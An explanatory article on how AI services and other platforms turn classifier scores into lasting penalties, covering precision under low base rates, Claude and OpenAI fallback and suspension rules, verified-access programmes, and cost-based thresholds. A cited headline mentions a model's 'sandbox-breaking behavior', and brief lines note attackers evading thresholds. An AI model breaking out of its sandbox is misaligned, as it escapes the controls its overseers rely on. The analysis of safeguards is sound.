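# When a Classifier's Guess Triggers a Lasting Penalty: Failure Modes of Automated Enforcement

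## From a probability score to a fixed penalty

Automated enforcement uses software to detect probable breaches of a rule and penalise them without a person deciding each case. Email providers use it against spam, banks use it against payment fraud, and companies that run AI chatbots use it against requests for dangerous help. Many of these systems use a classifier, a machine-learning model that scores how likely each case is to break a rule. The score is an estimate and is sometimes wrong, but the penalty that follows is usually definite and may last for months.

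### The four steps

Most automated enforcement systems follow the same steps. A classifier scores a case, which may be a message, a payment, a benefit claim or a whole conversation. The system flags the case if the score is at or above a set threshold, and a fixed rule attaches a penalty to the flag. The system then stores the penalty, for instance as a "restricted" entry in the account database, and checks every later request against it.

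Published definitions cover the first three steps well. *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, describes systems that classify what users post, "leading to a decision and governance outcome" such as removal or an account takedown. Bhavsar's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, a guide from the software company Splunk, describes guardrails, which are checks outside an AI model that can block, change or redirect its inputs, outputs or actions. It lists five parts: a detector, a threshold, an action, a fallback for when the guardrail itself fails, and a feedback loop for improving it. Neither definition covers how long the penalty lasts. A block on one message ends with that message, so the omission matters mainly for sticky restrictions, which are penalties that stay in force after the flagged event until they expire or are lifted by a person or an appeal. A user under such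 a restriction stays restricted even if their next hundred messages all score close to zero, because the system now reads the stored state instead of the score.

The third step is hard enforcement, meaning a fixed rule that applies the same penalty to every flagged case without further judgment. Gorwa and his co-authors use "hard" differently, for severe outcomes such as removal as opposed to mild ones such as showing a post to fewer people. Here, a mild penalty also counts as hard if a fixed rule applies it. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) formally defines a version for chatbots, the "hard gate". If the classifier labels a request safe, the chatbot answers normally. If the classifier labels it harmful, the user always gets a set refusal, regardless of the chatbot's own reading of the request. The paper's alternative puts the label and a short explanation in front of the request and lets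 the chatbot take both into account when it answers, so the rest of the evidence can still outweigh a wrong label.

A threshold discards the differences between scores on the same side of it. If the threshold is 0.7, a case scored 0.71 and a case scored 0.99 get the same flag and the same penalty. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the classifier is right, about 29 in 100 cases scored 0.71 are harmless, compared with 1 in 100 cases scored 0.99. A case scored 0.69 gets no penalty, although it is almost identical to the one scored 0.71. Thresholds also vary, so a flag alone doesn't show how sure the classifier was. In Bhavsar's sample settings, one guardrail blocks attempts to override a chatbot's instructions above a score of 80%, and another blocks toxic language above 0.10, but the two decisions look equally certain in a log that records only "blocked".

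Some researchers try to preserve the uncertainty for longer. *PL-Guard* (2026) feeds uncertain judgments about a text into a set of logical rules as probabilities, whereas an ordinary system would first round each one to yes or no. *ProbGuard* (2026) addresses an even earlier loss of information. A guardrail that reads only the words a language model produced ignores the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. Both approaches can improve the estimate, but the system must still decide whether to act, so it still needs a cut-off, applied after it has weighed more of the evidence.

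### Counting the errors

A classifier with a threshold can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case it flags, and a miss is a harmful case it does not flag. It is easy to eliminate one kind of error while ignoring the other. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and notes that a guard which blocks everything is sound and one which passes everything is permissive. The share of attacks caught is therefore of little use unless the vendor also reports how often the guard flags harmless cases.

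The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. It matters most to people who are penalized, because it is the chance that a flag was correct.

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

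| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | about 590 | about 999,410 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by 590, or about 15%, so roughly 85 of every 100 flags are on harmless people. The classifier is still right in 99.95% of sessions, and an operator could truthfully advertise that figure. It is calculated over all sessions, while precision is calculated only over the flagged ones.

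The false-positive rate in this example comes from *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post by the AI company Anthropic. It reports that the company's safeguard against requests for weapons-related help refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of traffic. The other two inputs are assumed round numbers, and the example counts sessions, whereas Anthropic counted queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the same system, gives a rate of 0.38% for the previous generation. At that rate, the million sessions would produce about 3,800 false flags, and precision would fall to roughly 2%.

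In general terms, if d is the share of harmful cases caught, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, calculate the effect for a hypothetical defence against callers who use a faked voice or face. It stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of honest calls alone. If 1% of calls are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions hit a real attack. With the same defence, the figure falls to 8.3% at one attack per thousand calls and 0.9% at one per ten thousand.

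A classifier's flags are more often correct when violations are more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimates that about 8% of real queries to language models are malicious, and calculates that a detector which is right about 90% of malicious and 90% of benign queries would be correct in only 44% of its flags. At the same base rate, the classifier in the table above would be correct in more than 99% of its flags because its false-positive rate is far lower. The 15% precision applies to a service where serious violations are very rare, and an operator who does not know the base rate does not know the precision either.

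Tests of real tools also find low precision. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are made up, only about 4% of the references flagged by the language model GPT-5.1 would actually be made up. These figures imply that the model was only about twice as likely to flag a made-up reference as a genuine one.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) measures a tool's selectivity by its likelihood ratio, d divided by f, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. For at least half of a tool's flags to be correct, this ratio must be at least (1 − b) / b, which is 99 at a base rate of 1%. In the example of the million sessions, the required ratio is 9,999, but the classifier's is 1,800. Its false-positive rate would have to drop from 0.05% to about 0.009% for half its flags to be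 correct. The paper is about tools that help US courts decide whom to detain before trial. About 3% of defendants are re-arrested for violence in that period, so the required ratio is 32, and the published evidence puts current tools somewhere between 2 and 6.

Computer security researchers already knew about this problem. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considered a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins. With a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson expected the officer on duty to learn to ignore such an alarm. This is bad for security but protects innocent people, because an officer who distrusts the alarm won't punish anyone based on it. Hard enforcement removes the officer, so the rule treats the five-hundredth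 false flag exactly as it did the first. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* identifies acting on every signal when most are false as the costly mistake, but concedes that a detector is useless if nobody heeds its signals.

### How hard a penalty is to undo

Whether 15% precision is tolerable depends on what happens to the 85% who are flagged wrongly. Ho and her co-authors make a similar point about calls, that a telephone check before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. In the example, the service wrongly penalizes 500 people to stop 90 harmful sessions. Those 500 people have to rephrase a question if the penalty is one refused answer, but they lose their accounts if it is a permanent ban.

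Penalties form a rough ladder, from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Penalty | What lifts it | What the user may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| One blocked request | Trying again | A little time |
| Restricted session | Starting a new session | The work and context in the old one |
| Timed account limit | The end of the period | Whatever fell due in the meantime |
| Permanent ban | A successful appeal | Contacts, audience, months of use |
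| Deletion of data or loss of income | A backup or a back payment, if there is one | The data itself; a home or business that depended on the money |

The middle column concerns formal reversibility, which means that a procedure exists to lift the penalty. The right-hand column concerns practical reversibility, which means that the loss can be made good. Lifting a penalty doesn't always repair the loss. An agency can resume a stopped benefit and pay the arrears in full, but the recipient may have lost their flat by then. A platform can reopen an account after half a year, by which time the customers who used to write to it have gone elsewhere. Closing an account also removes everything harmless in it and can lock the owner out of other sites that accept the same login.

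Designers can easily overestimate how reversible their penalties are, because they can see and test the button that lifts a penalty, while the losses occur in someone else's life. A wrong restriction rarely does lasting damage if it ends within the hour, but it may do a lot if it lasts three weeks. The ladder therefore shows only the typical order of penalties. A three-day freeze on a shop's payments in the week before Christmas can do more harm than a permanent ban from a site the user had stopped visiting.

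### Why designers use fixed rules anyway

Speed is one reason. Bhavsar puts the time available to a guardrail at 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is too short for a human reviewer to read a message. Some laws also require quick action. Gorwa et al. cite Germany's NetzDG, which gives platforms a very short window to take down illegal posts.

Scale is another reason to automate enforcement. After a gunman streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch in 2019, users tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times within a day, and the company's systems automatically blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts. This is a strong argument for automation but a weaker one for acting on a classifier's guess. Facebook had added digital fingerprints of about 800 versions of the video to a shared database, and recognising a copy of known material is easier than predicting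 whether something new breaks a rule.

A fixed rule also treats equal scores the same way at any time, and auditors can check it. But this consistency covers only the third step of the pipeline. If the score is noisy, two nearly identical users can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and a consistently applied rule will treat them differently. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that enforcing rules at the scale of online speech is always probabilistic and always involves error. On that view, designers can choose which errors to make more often and how severe their consequences are, but they cannot eliminate error.

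The last reason for using a fixed rule is that users cannot argue their way out of the penalty. A moderator may give in to a persistent user, and a chatbot that only receives a warning label may accept a clever story about why the label does not apply. Under a fixed rule, attackers have to try to manipulate the score instead. However, honest users with a good explanation also have no one to give it to.

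All four are reasons to act at once and without discussion. They give much less support for a penalty that outlasts the emergency, when there is time to look again. A separate argument for lasting penalties is that an attacker who loses only one request can reword it and try again, and a lasting restriction prevents those retries. This is a fair argument for restricting the 90, but it doesn't justify restricting the 500, who are subject to the same stored state.

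This design can fail in several ways. A threshold that suited a mild penalty can stay unchanged after someone attaches a more severe one. A false-positive rate may look negligible for one check, but the risk of a wrongful flag accumulates when the system checks the same person hundreds of times. Once the system has shut out a harmless user, it stops collecting the evidence that would expose the mistake, so the restriction can persist uncorrected (lock-in). Determined attackers learn to score just below the threshold or to get someone else flagged. Appeals help only the people who file them, often after the most important losses have become permanent.

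## How AI services turn a flag into a lasting restriction

Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex) publish help pages for users whose requests their classifiers have flagged. Together, these pages show how a classifier's score leads to a flag and then a restriction. Both companies also sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests directly to a model.

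AI services' restrictions differ in trigger, scope, duration and exit. The trigger is what starts a restriction, either one flag or a build-up of flags. The scope is what the restriction covers, from a single conversation to everyone who uses a company's product. The duration is how long it lasts if nobody intervenes, and the exit is whatever ends it sooner, such as a click, an application or a reply from a support desk.

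### Claude: a conversation moves to a weaker model

Claude's classifiers run on every request to the newer models. According to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, they check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected apps. A user can therefore trigger a flag without typing anything suspicious. For example, a request to summarize a news story about a computer virus might be flagged because the web page quotes the virus's code.

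The consequence depends on the kind of flag. These are the rules for Opus 5.5, the model that Anthropic recommends for most everyday work:

| Flag | Example | What happens | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Writing code that exploits a security hole | Opus 4.8 answers instead | No |
| Biology | Dual-use questions in virology or toxicology | Opus 5 answers instead | Yes |
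| Frontier AI development | Low-level code for certain AI chips | Opus 5 answers instead | Yes |
| Distillation (copying a model by training another on its output) | Asking for the model's internal reasoning word for word | No model answers | Yes |

Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model on general release, follows the same routes for the two largest subjects. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity flags go to Opus 4.8 and biology flags go to Opus 5.

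In the Claude apps, the system reruns the flagged request on the weaker model within the same conversation. It shows a notice and labels the answer with the weaker model's name. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported hidden weakening of answers about AI development when Fable 5 came out. After the rerun, the apps' model menu stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation, so that model also answers later questions on unrelated topics, such as train times.

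On paper, this is one of the mildest sticky restrictions because the user can switch back at any time. But the flagged text stays in the conversation, where the classifiers read it again with the next request and may flag that request too. Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message before they retry. This is easy if they typed the flagged words themselves, but if the words came from a long file or a search result, they may have to guess which passage triggered the flag. In the API, a refusal comes with a policy area and a short explanation, but the sample explanation in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* is only that the request "could enable cyber harm", with no reference to any part of the text. Starting a new conversation removes the flagged text, but also all the useful work in the old conversation.

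Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

Developers who use the API receive only a refusal unless they request fallback to another model. With fallback enabled, the API records which model took over and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it for about an hour. Anthropic gives cost as the reason, since the original model would predictably decline each time. The record contains the second model's name and a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the conversation so far. It applies only within the customer's organisation and only to requests sent with fallback enabled. Replies to requests sent straight to the second model carry no marker of a switch, because no model declined those requests, so developers have to check the usage record to find them.

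Many applications run several AI agents at once. When a classifier flags one of them, the restriction applies only to that agent, which moves to the weaker model while the others stay on Fable (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

Flags can also cost money. When Fable 5 launched in June, Bricken and colleagues told developers that Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. Anthropic now charges for biology, distillation and frontier AI flags, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It says these are the categories in which it measures few false positives. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. At that price, a wrongly flagged biology request with 100,000 tokens of prior conversation costs up to $1, and the user pays separately for the weaker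 model's answer. If a block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the part already written, whatever the category.

It makes sense to limit the extra penalty to cases where the classifier is wrong less often, but many of the people penalized may still be harmless, as in the earlier example of a million sessions.

Anthropic has made flags rarer. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August after many false positives. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, later reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic calls as strong as before. The fallback now affects fewer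 people, but it still moves them to the same older models.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system that rates conversations after Claude has answered. Claude itself writes a short safety assessment, which includes a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, this assessment catches 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would produce 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, which would be far too many for an automatic penalty but may be tolerable for deciding what a human reviewer reads first.

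### OpenAI: accounts and organisations

OpenAI's restrictions can extend well beyond one conversation. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes how Codex handled flagged requests in early 2026. Codex sent each flagged request to GPT-5.2, a model less capable of hacking. After repeated flags, it sent every request from the account to that model until the enforcement expired or the user resolved the flags through OpenAI's verified-access programme.

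By June, OpenAI had a different system for its GPT-5.6 models, which used extra safety checks. In these checks, an automated system examines the request or the answer before the user sees the result. If the answer passes, it continues after a delay. Otherwise the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. OpenAI said the content of the current request or response could trigger a check, which ended with that request. The other possible trigger was a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems had rated as potentially risky. In that case, the checks could run on every request the account sent to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, including those on unrelated subjects such as cooking or contract law. OpenAI also planned to apply the checks across products, so a week of security work in Codex could slow down the same person's ChatGPT.

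These account-level checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them, so OpenAI gave no fixed duration. A penetration tester attacks computer systems with their owners' permission, and this normal work might draw a false flag every five days. If the checks lasted seven days and each flag restarted that period, the checks would never end unless the tester stopped work for a week. The thumbs-down button sent feedback to OpenAI but didn't immediately lift the checks. Users could retry a delayed request on a faster, less capable model, and those repeatedly blocked on clearly harmless work could write to support.

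OpenAI then rewrote the article, and by the end of July *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covered only checks on single requests, leaving out the account-level checks, the extensions and the faster model. OpenAI did not announce that the account-level checks had ended. In mid-November, it still warned approved security users that they might see a message about temporarily limited access or rerouting to a fallback model. It is therefore unclear whether the account-level checks documented in mid-2026 are still in use.

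The rules for the API are more explicit. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* applies to API models that the company rates High or Critical for hacking ability. If suspicious activity in a customer's traffic exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access, and requests then return an error. The customer is often a business whose product runs on the model and serves thousands of end users through one account. OpenAI asks such businesses to attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, to every request. A business that omits these identifiers risks suspension of its whole organisation, whereas including them lets OpenAI suspend only the user concerned, which it does after human review and warnings.

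End users have no say in whether a company adds identifiers. If a tutoring company with 10,000 students never added them, one student who experiments with malware could cause all the others to lose their tutor. The restriction lasts seven days, though customers who believe it is wrong and need access sooner can contact support. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

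OpenAI follows a different procedure for its general checks, which it currently uses mainly for biology and chemistry. When an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated grace period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Under the cybersecurity rule, the seven days are the penalty itself. A developer who confuses the two could mistake the grace period for a temporary suspension and wait for it to end instead of acting before the deadline.

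Individual end users face the harshest documented outcome under these general checks. OpenAI may first delay a user's answers while it checks them. After what it considers a high-confidence violation, it blocks the user's identifier from its models, and it says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier." The business could in principle issue a new identifier, but OpenAI asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A wrongly blocked user therefore has no formal way to regain access, even if everyone involved agrees that the block was a mistake. OpenAI does offer people with their own OpenAI accounts a review of account warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures.

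### What the design choices do to harmless users

| Restriction | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps: fallback | One flag | One conversation | Rest of the conversation | Switching back; editing the flagged text |
| Claude API: remembered fallback | One flag | One conversation | About an hour | A request without the fallback setting |
| OpenAI: account-level checks (June 2026) | Many recent flags | All requests to certain models | Variable; new flags extend it | Waiting; support |
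| OpenAI API: cybersecurity suspension | Traffic above a threshold | One end user or the whole organisation | Seven days | Support |
| OpenAI API: blocked identifier | One high-confidence violation | One end user | No end date | None at present |

A single flag triggers Claude's fallback, but the user can undo it. OpenAI mostly waits for flags to accumulate before it imposes a heavier restriction, which protects a casual user who gets one stray flag. This gives less protection to people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, because their false flags come in clusters. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), from the same developer's blog, lists tasks that have set off the cybersecurity classifier: reviewing how a program stores its passwords and keys, assessing a known weakness in a software component, and writing a tool that feeds a program random input to find bugs. An engineer who does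 these tasks every day can build up a record like an attacker's.

The scope of a penalty can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. If a correct flag on one person suspends a whole organisation, everyone else in it loses access despite doing nothing harmful, and a better classifier would not help them. Restricting only the flagged person requires the system to tell users apart, which under OpenAI's rules depends on a decision by the product's developer.

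After a fallback, an attacker can switch back to the stronger Claude model as easily as anyone else. This weakens security little because the classifiers check the next request anyway, and those repeated checks provide most of the protection. Anthropic could return users to their chosen model after each flagged request without helping attackers much, although the flagged text would often trigger another fallback and users would wait longer for each answer. OpenAI's suspensions give more protection because they stop an attacker from retrying for a week, but a harmless customer also loses access for that week unless support acts sooner.

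### Verified access as an exit for professionals

Both companies offer verified-access programmes for people who keep getting flagged for legitimate work. They check an applicant's identity and work, then relax some safeguards for that person or organisation. When OpenAI started its programme in February, it explained that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair a system or from someone who wants to break into it. OpenAI concluded that it should also consider who is asking (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

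In the earlier example, one session in 10,000 was harmful and about 15% of flags were correct. If only one in 100,000 sessions from verified professionals is harmful, fewer than 2% of the same classifier's flags on those sessions would be correct. The true figure would probably be even lower, because harmless security work looks more suspicious than harmless cooking questions. Almost every automatic penalty against these professionals would then be a mistake, so it is reasonable to flag them less readily.

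Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, and individuals on a paid plan can apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and Specialized Access is for those that test critical systems such as power grids. Individuals show a government photo ID and describe their security work. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access may need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and either a redacted report or a client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer because of high demand. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

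OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced, authorised security assessments. Even after approval, OpenAI leaves the relaxed safeguards off by default, so an administrator may have to enable them and the user may have to turn them on for a request. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models.

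These programmes make future flags less likely but do little to undo the harm from an earlier one. Approval depends on the applicant, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the flagged request was harmful. In October, Anthropic listed possible reasons for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies. The programmes also don't cover every model. Fable is missing from Anthropic's list of included models, so a tester who keeps getting flags on Fable has to change models as well as apply. The instructions can also be out of date. In early November, Anthropic's help article on fallbacks still told Opus 5.5 users that the programme excluded their model, a month after Anthropic had opened it to them.

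Some people can't apply at all. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan complains of repeated warnings and refusals on a personal account. The biology programme requires an institutional account, which the virologist's university does not have. This is one person's unconfirmed complaint, but it fits the published rules. OpenAI considers biology applications only from researchers at approved organisations, and Anthropic also restricts its life sciences programme to organisations. A freelance researcher or a scientist at a poorer university may do the same work as a verified colleague but have no similar way to avoid the restrictions.

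Both companies warn that approved users will still meet some blocks, and both can withdraw access. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to keep a physical security key registered to their account, and those who don't can lose their approval. Such rules make sense because a stolen verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. But members can also lose access through no fault of their own. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and told their owners to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision.

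## Setting a threshold when the penalty is hard to undo

A score of 0.6 may justify refusing one answer but is poor grounds for closing an account. Decision theory offers a formula for how far the threshold should rise as a wrongful penalty becomes more harmful. The formula works only if the scores are real probabilities, and tests of current guardrail models show that their scores often aren't.

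### The cost-based threshold

Suppose that a case has a probability p of being harmful. If the system penalizes it, the penalty is a mistake with probability 1 − p and costs C_FP, the damage done by a false positive. If the system leaves the case alone, that is a mistake with probability p and costs C_miss, the damage done by a miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Penalizing is therefore better when

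(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_miss

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so any unit will do. The costs below are invented, with a miss always costing 100.

| Wrongful penalty | Cost to a harmless user | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One refused answer | 1 | 1% |
| A lost day of work | 25 | 20% |
| A month without the account | 100 | 50% |
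| Permanent loss of the account | 300 | 75% |
| Loss of a livelihood | 900 | 90% |

Many programs use a 50% threshold by default, which is right only if wrongly penalizing someone is as harmful as missing a violation. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, says in *decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* that this default is probably not the best choice for a given task.

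The table shows what goes wrong when an operator attaches a heavier penalty to an old threshold. With a 1% threshold, the system refuses to answer someone who has a 10% chance of being harmful, which is sensible. If the same flag now closes the account, the expected harm from the penalty is 0.9 × 300 = 270, while the expected harm from doing nothing is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The system now does far more harm than it prevents, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

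An operator can also apply the rule to flags in bulk. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the classifier flagged 90 harmful sessions and about 500 harmless ones. Penalizing all of them is worthwhile only if missing a harmful session does more than about 5.6 times (500/90) as much harm as a wrongful penalty. This is easily true when the penalty is a refusal to answer a question about weapons. If the penalty is loss of the account, the service does 150,000 units of harm to prevent 9,000, using the values in the table.

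The hard part is deciding what to include in C_FP. It should include whatever the user can't get back, even after a successful appeal. If half of all wrongly penalized users win an appeal, and winning repairs two-thirds of their loss, the average loss falls from 300 to 200 and the threshold from 75% to 67%. But a company may count only its own losses. When it closes a harmless account, it loses a subscription, while the user may lose a client. If it enters 3 instead of 300, the threshold drops to about 3%. The formula can't correct this, but if the company writes down the values it used, other people can dispute them.

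### Longer penalties also prevent more harm

One reasonable objection is that the table sets the harm from a miss at 100 for every penalty, as if closing an account prevented no more harm than refusing one answer. A longer penalty may prevent much more, because it also stops retries.

C_miss should be the harm that the particular penalty would prevent. If a refusal prevents 100 units of harm and does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user, an account closure that does 300 units would have to prevent 30,000 to justify the same threshold. It might prevent that much if the attacker would otherwise make hundreds of attempts and many of them would succeed. But if a classifier checks every new request anyway, as Anthropic's does after a fallback, a closure prevents only the harm from requests the classifier would miss. It prevents even less if the attacker can open another account.

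The threshold also depends on whether the operator judges a penalty as a whole or by what it adds to a milder one. Suppose that a suspension, including the refusal that comes with it, does 300 units of harm to a harmless user and prevents 150 units of harm by a harmful one. Judged as a whole, its threshold is 300/450, or 67%, so the operator would suspend a user with a 70% chance of being harmful. But the refusal alone prevents 100 of those 150 units and does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user. Adding the suspension prevents only 50 more units and does 299 more units of harm to a harmless user, so its threshold is 299/349, or 86%. At 70%, the refusal alone has an expected net benefit of 69.7 units, compared with 15 for the suspension.

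The same test applies to each extra day. The twentieth day of a suspension prevents little harm if the attacker left on the second, but a harmless user may miss a deadline that day. The harm to users can also shrink over time, since someone who has already moved to a competitor hardly notices another week. The objection is right that duration belongs on both sides of the formula, but it doesn't show that long penalties prevent more harm than they cause. To judge that, an operator would need to know how soon blocked attackers return and how many of them would then get past the ordinary checks.

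### The value of waiting

The cost-based rule compares a penalty now with no penalty, but a system can often decide later. Two economics papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and one by Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions that can be postponed. A government can't restore a valley it has flooded for a dam, but if it waits, it can still build the dam next year. If it expects to learn more in the meantime, waiting has an additional value, called option value, because it keeps the choice open. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages ignores this value and so chooses the irreversible project too often.

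An account with an 80% chance of being harmful is above the 75% threshold for closure. Closing it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 300 = 60, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Suppose the service can instead restrict the account's riskiest feature for a day while it gathers more evidence. That day does 2 units of harm to a harmless user and lets a harmful user do 5, for an expected loss of 4.4. If the new evidence leads to the right decision 90% of the time, the remaining mistakes add an expected loss of 14, with 8 from harmful accounts that the service clears and 6 from harmless ones that it closes. The total is 18.4, less than a third of the expected loss from closing the account at once.

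Waiting is useful only if it brings new evidence. Running the same classifier on the same text a day later incurs a loss of 4.4 and gives the operator no new information, and a restricted user may produce little new evidence. A miss can also be irreversible. A bank can't always recover money that has left the country, and a chatbot can't take back instructions for making a weapon. This is a reason to block the single request immediately and postpone the decision about the account.

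Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives a rule with a similar adjustment for guardrails on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending emails or moving money. Ray's rule includes a "continuation gap", the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after letting the action through. If the gap is zero, the rule reduces to the cost-based threshold. For a gap of G, the threshold becomes

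(C_FP + G) / (C_FP + C_miss)

If a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100, blocking is justified once the probability of an attack exceeds 1%. If the block also starts a restriction with a net expected harm of 20, that threshold rises to 21%. The net harm can also be negative, because blocking an attacker now may prevent later attacks. The threshold then falls, so the formula also covers the objection about longer penalties.

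A fixed threshold can be a poor choice when a block changes what happens next. Ray analyzes a small mathematical model in which a blocked agent tries once more. The retry's own score is uninformative, but the retry is much more likely to be harmful if the first score was high. With the risk of a harmful action capped at 5%, the best fixed threshold blocks an average of 1.14 harmless actions per task, while the best rule that also uses the first score blocks 0.55. A system that stores a user's history can therefore use it to penalize fewer harmless people, although the restrictions in the previous section use it mainly to extend penalties.

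### The reject option

A system can also decline to decide and pass the case to a slower check or a person. Ray traces this idea, the reject option, to a 1970 paper by the computer scientist C. K. Chow. If a referral costs r and always leads to the right decision, the system should choose the cheapest of three options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the case alone | p × C_miss |
| Penalize it | (1 − p) × C_FP |
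| Refer it | r |

If missing a harmful account counts as a loss of 100, wrongly closing an account as 300 and referring a case as 5, the system should leave an account alone when its probability of being harmful is below 5%, close it automatically when the probability is above 98.3%, and refer everything in between. The single threshold of 75% is right only for a system that cannot refer cases. Referral is worthwhile only when both possible mistakes would cause a much larger loss than the check. Wrongly refusing an answer, for example, causes a loss of at most 1, so a check with a loss of 5 makes no sense.

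In practice the check also makes mistakes, which raises r and narrows the range. The bigger problem is that the reject option catches mistakes only when the classifier is unsure. If the classifier wrongly gives an account a score of 0.99, the system closes the account without referring it.

### Measuring calibration

All these calculations treat the score as the probability of harm. Scores are perfectly calibrated if, for every value s, a fraction s of the cases scored s are harmful. No finite sample contains enough cases at every exact score to test this, so researchers group similar scores into bins.

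A reliability diagram plots the average score in each bin against the share of cases in it that turned out to be harmful. If the scores are well calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, because fewer cases were harmful than the scores implied. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average score − observed share of harmful cases|

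Many studies apply the same calculation to the classifier's confidence in whichever label it chose, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe".

The expected calibration error (ECE) is an average, so it can hide errors in the scores that lead to penalties. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases have scores around 0.1, and 10% of them are harmful, while the other 200 have scores around 0.9, but only 60% of them are harmful. The gaps between the scores and the actual rates are 0 and 0.3, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Despite this fairly good ECE, a system with a 75% threshold would penalize all 200 high-scoring cases, even though their true rate of 60% is too low to justify any of those penalties. For a severe penalty, the gap just above the threshold is more informative than the ECE.

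### Overconfident classifiers

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small network of an older design with a much deeper one on the same image-recognition task. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. A network can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident about examples it already classifies correctly. In one run, this reduced the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities less reliable. Developers who select models for accuracy can therefore get less reliable confidence scores.

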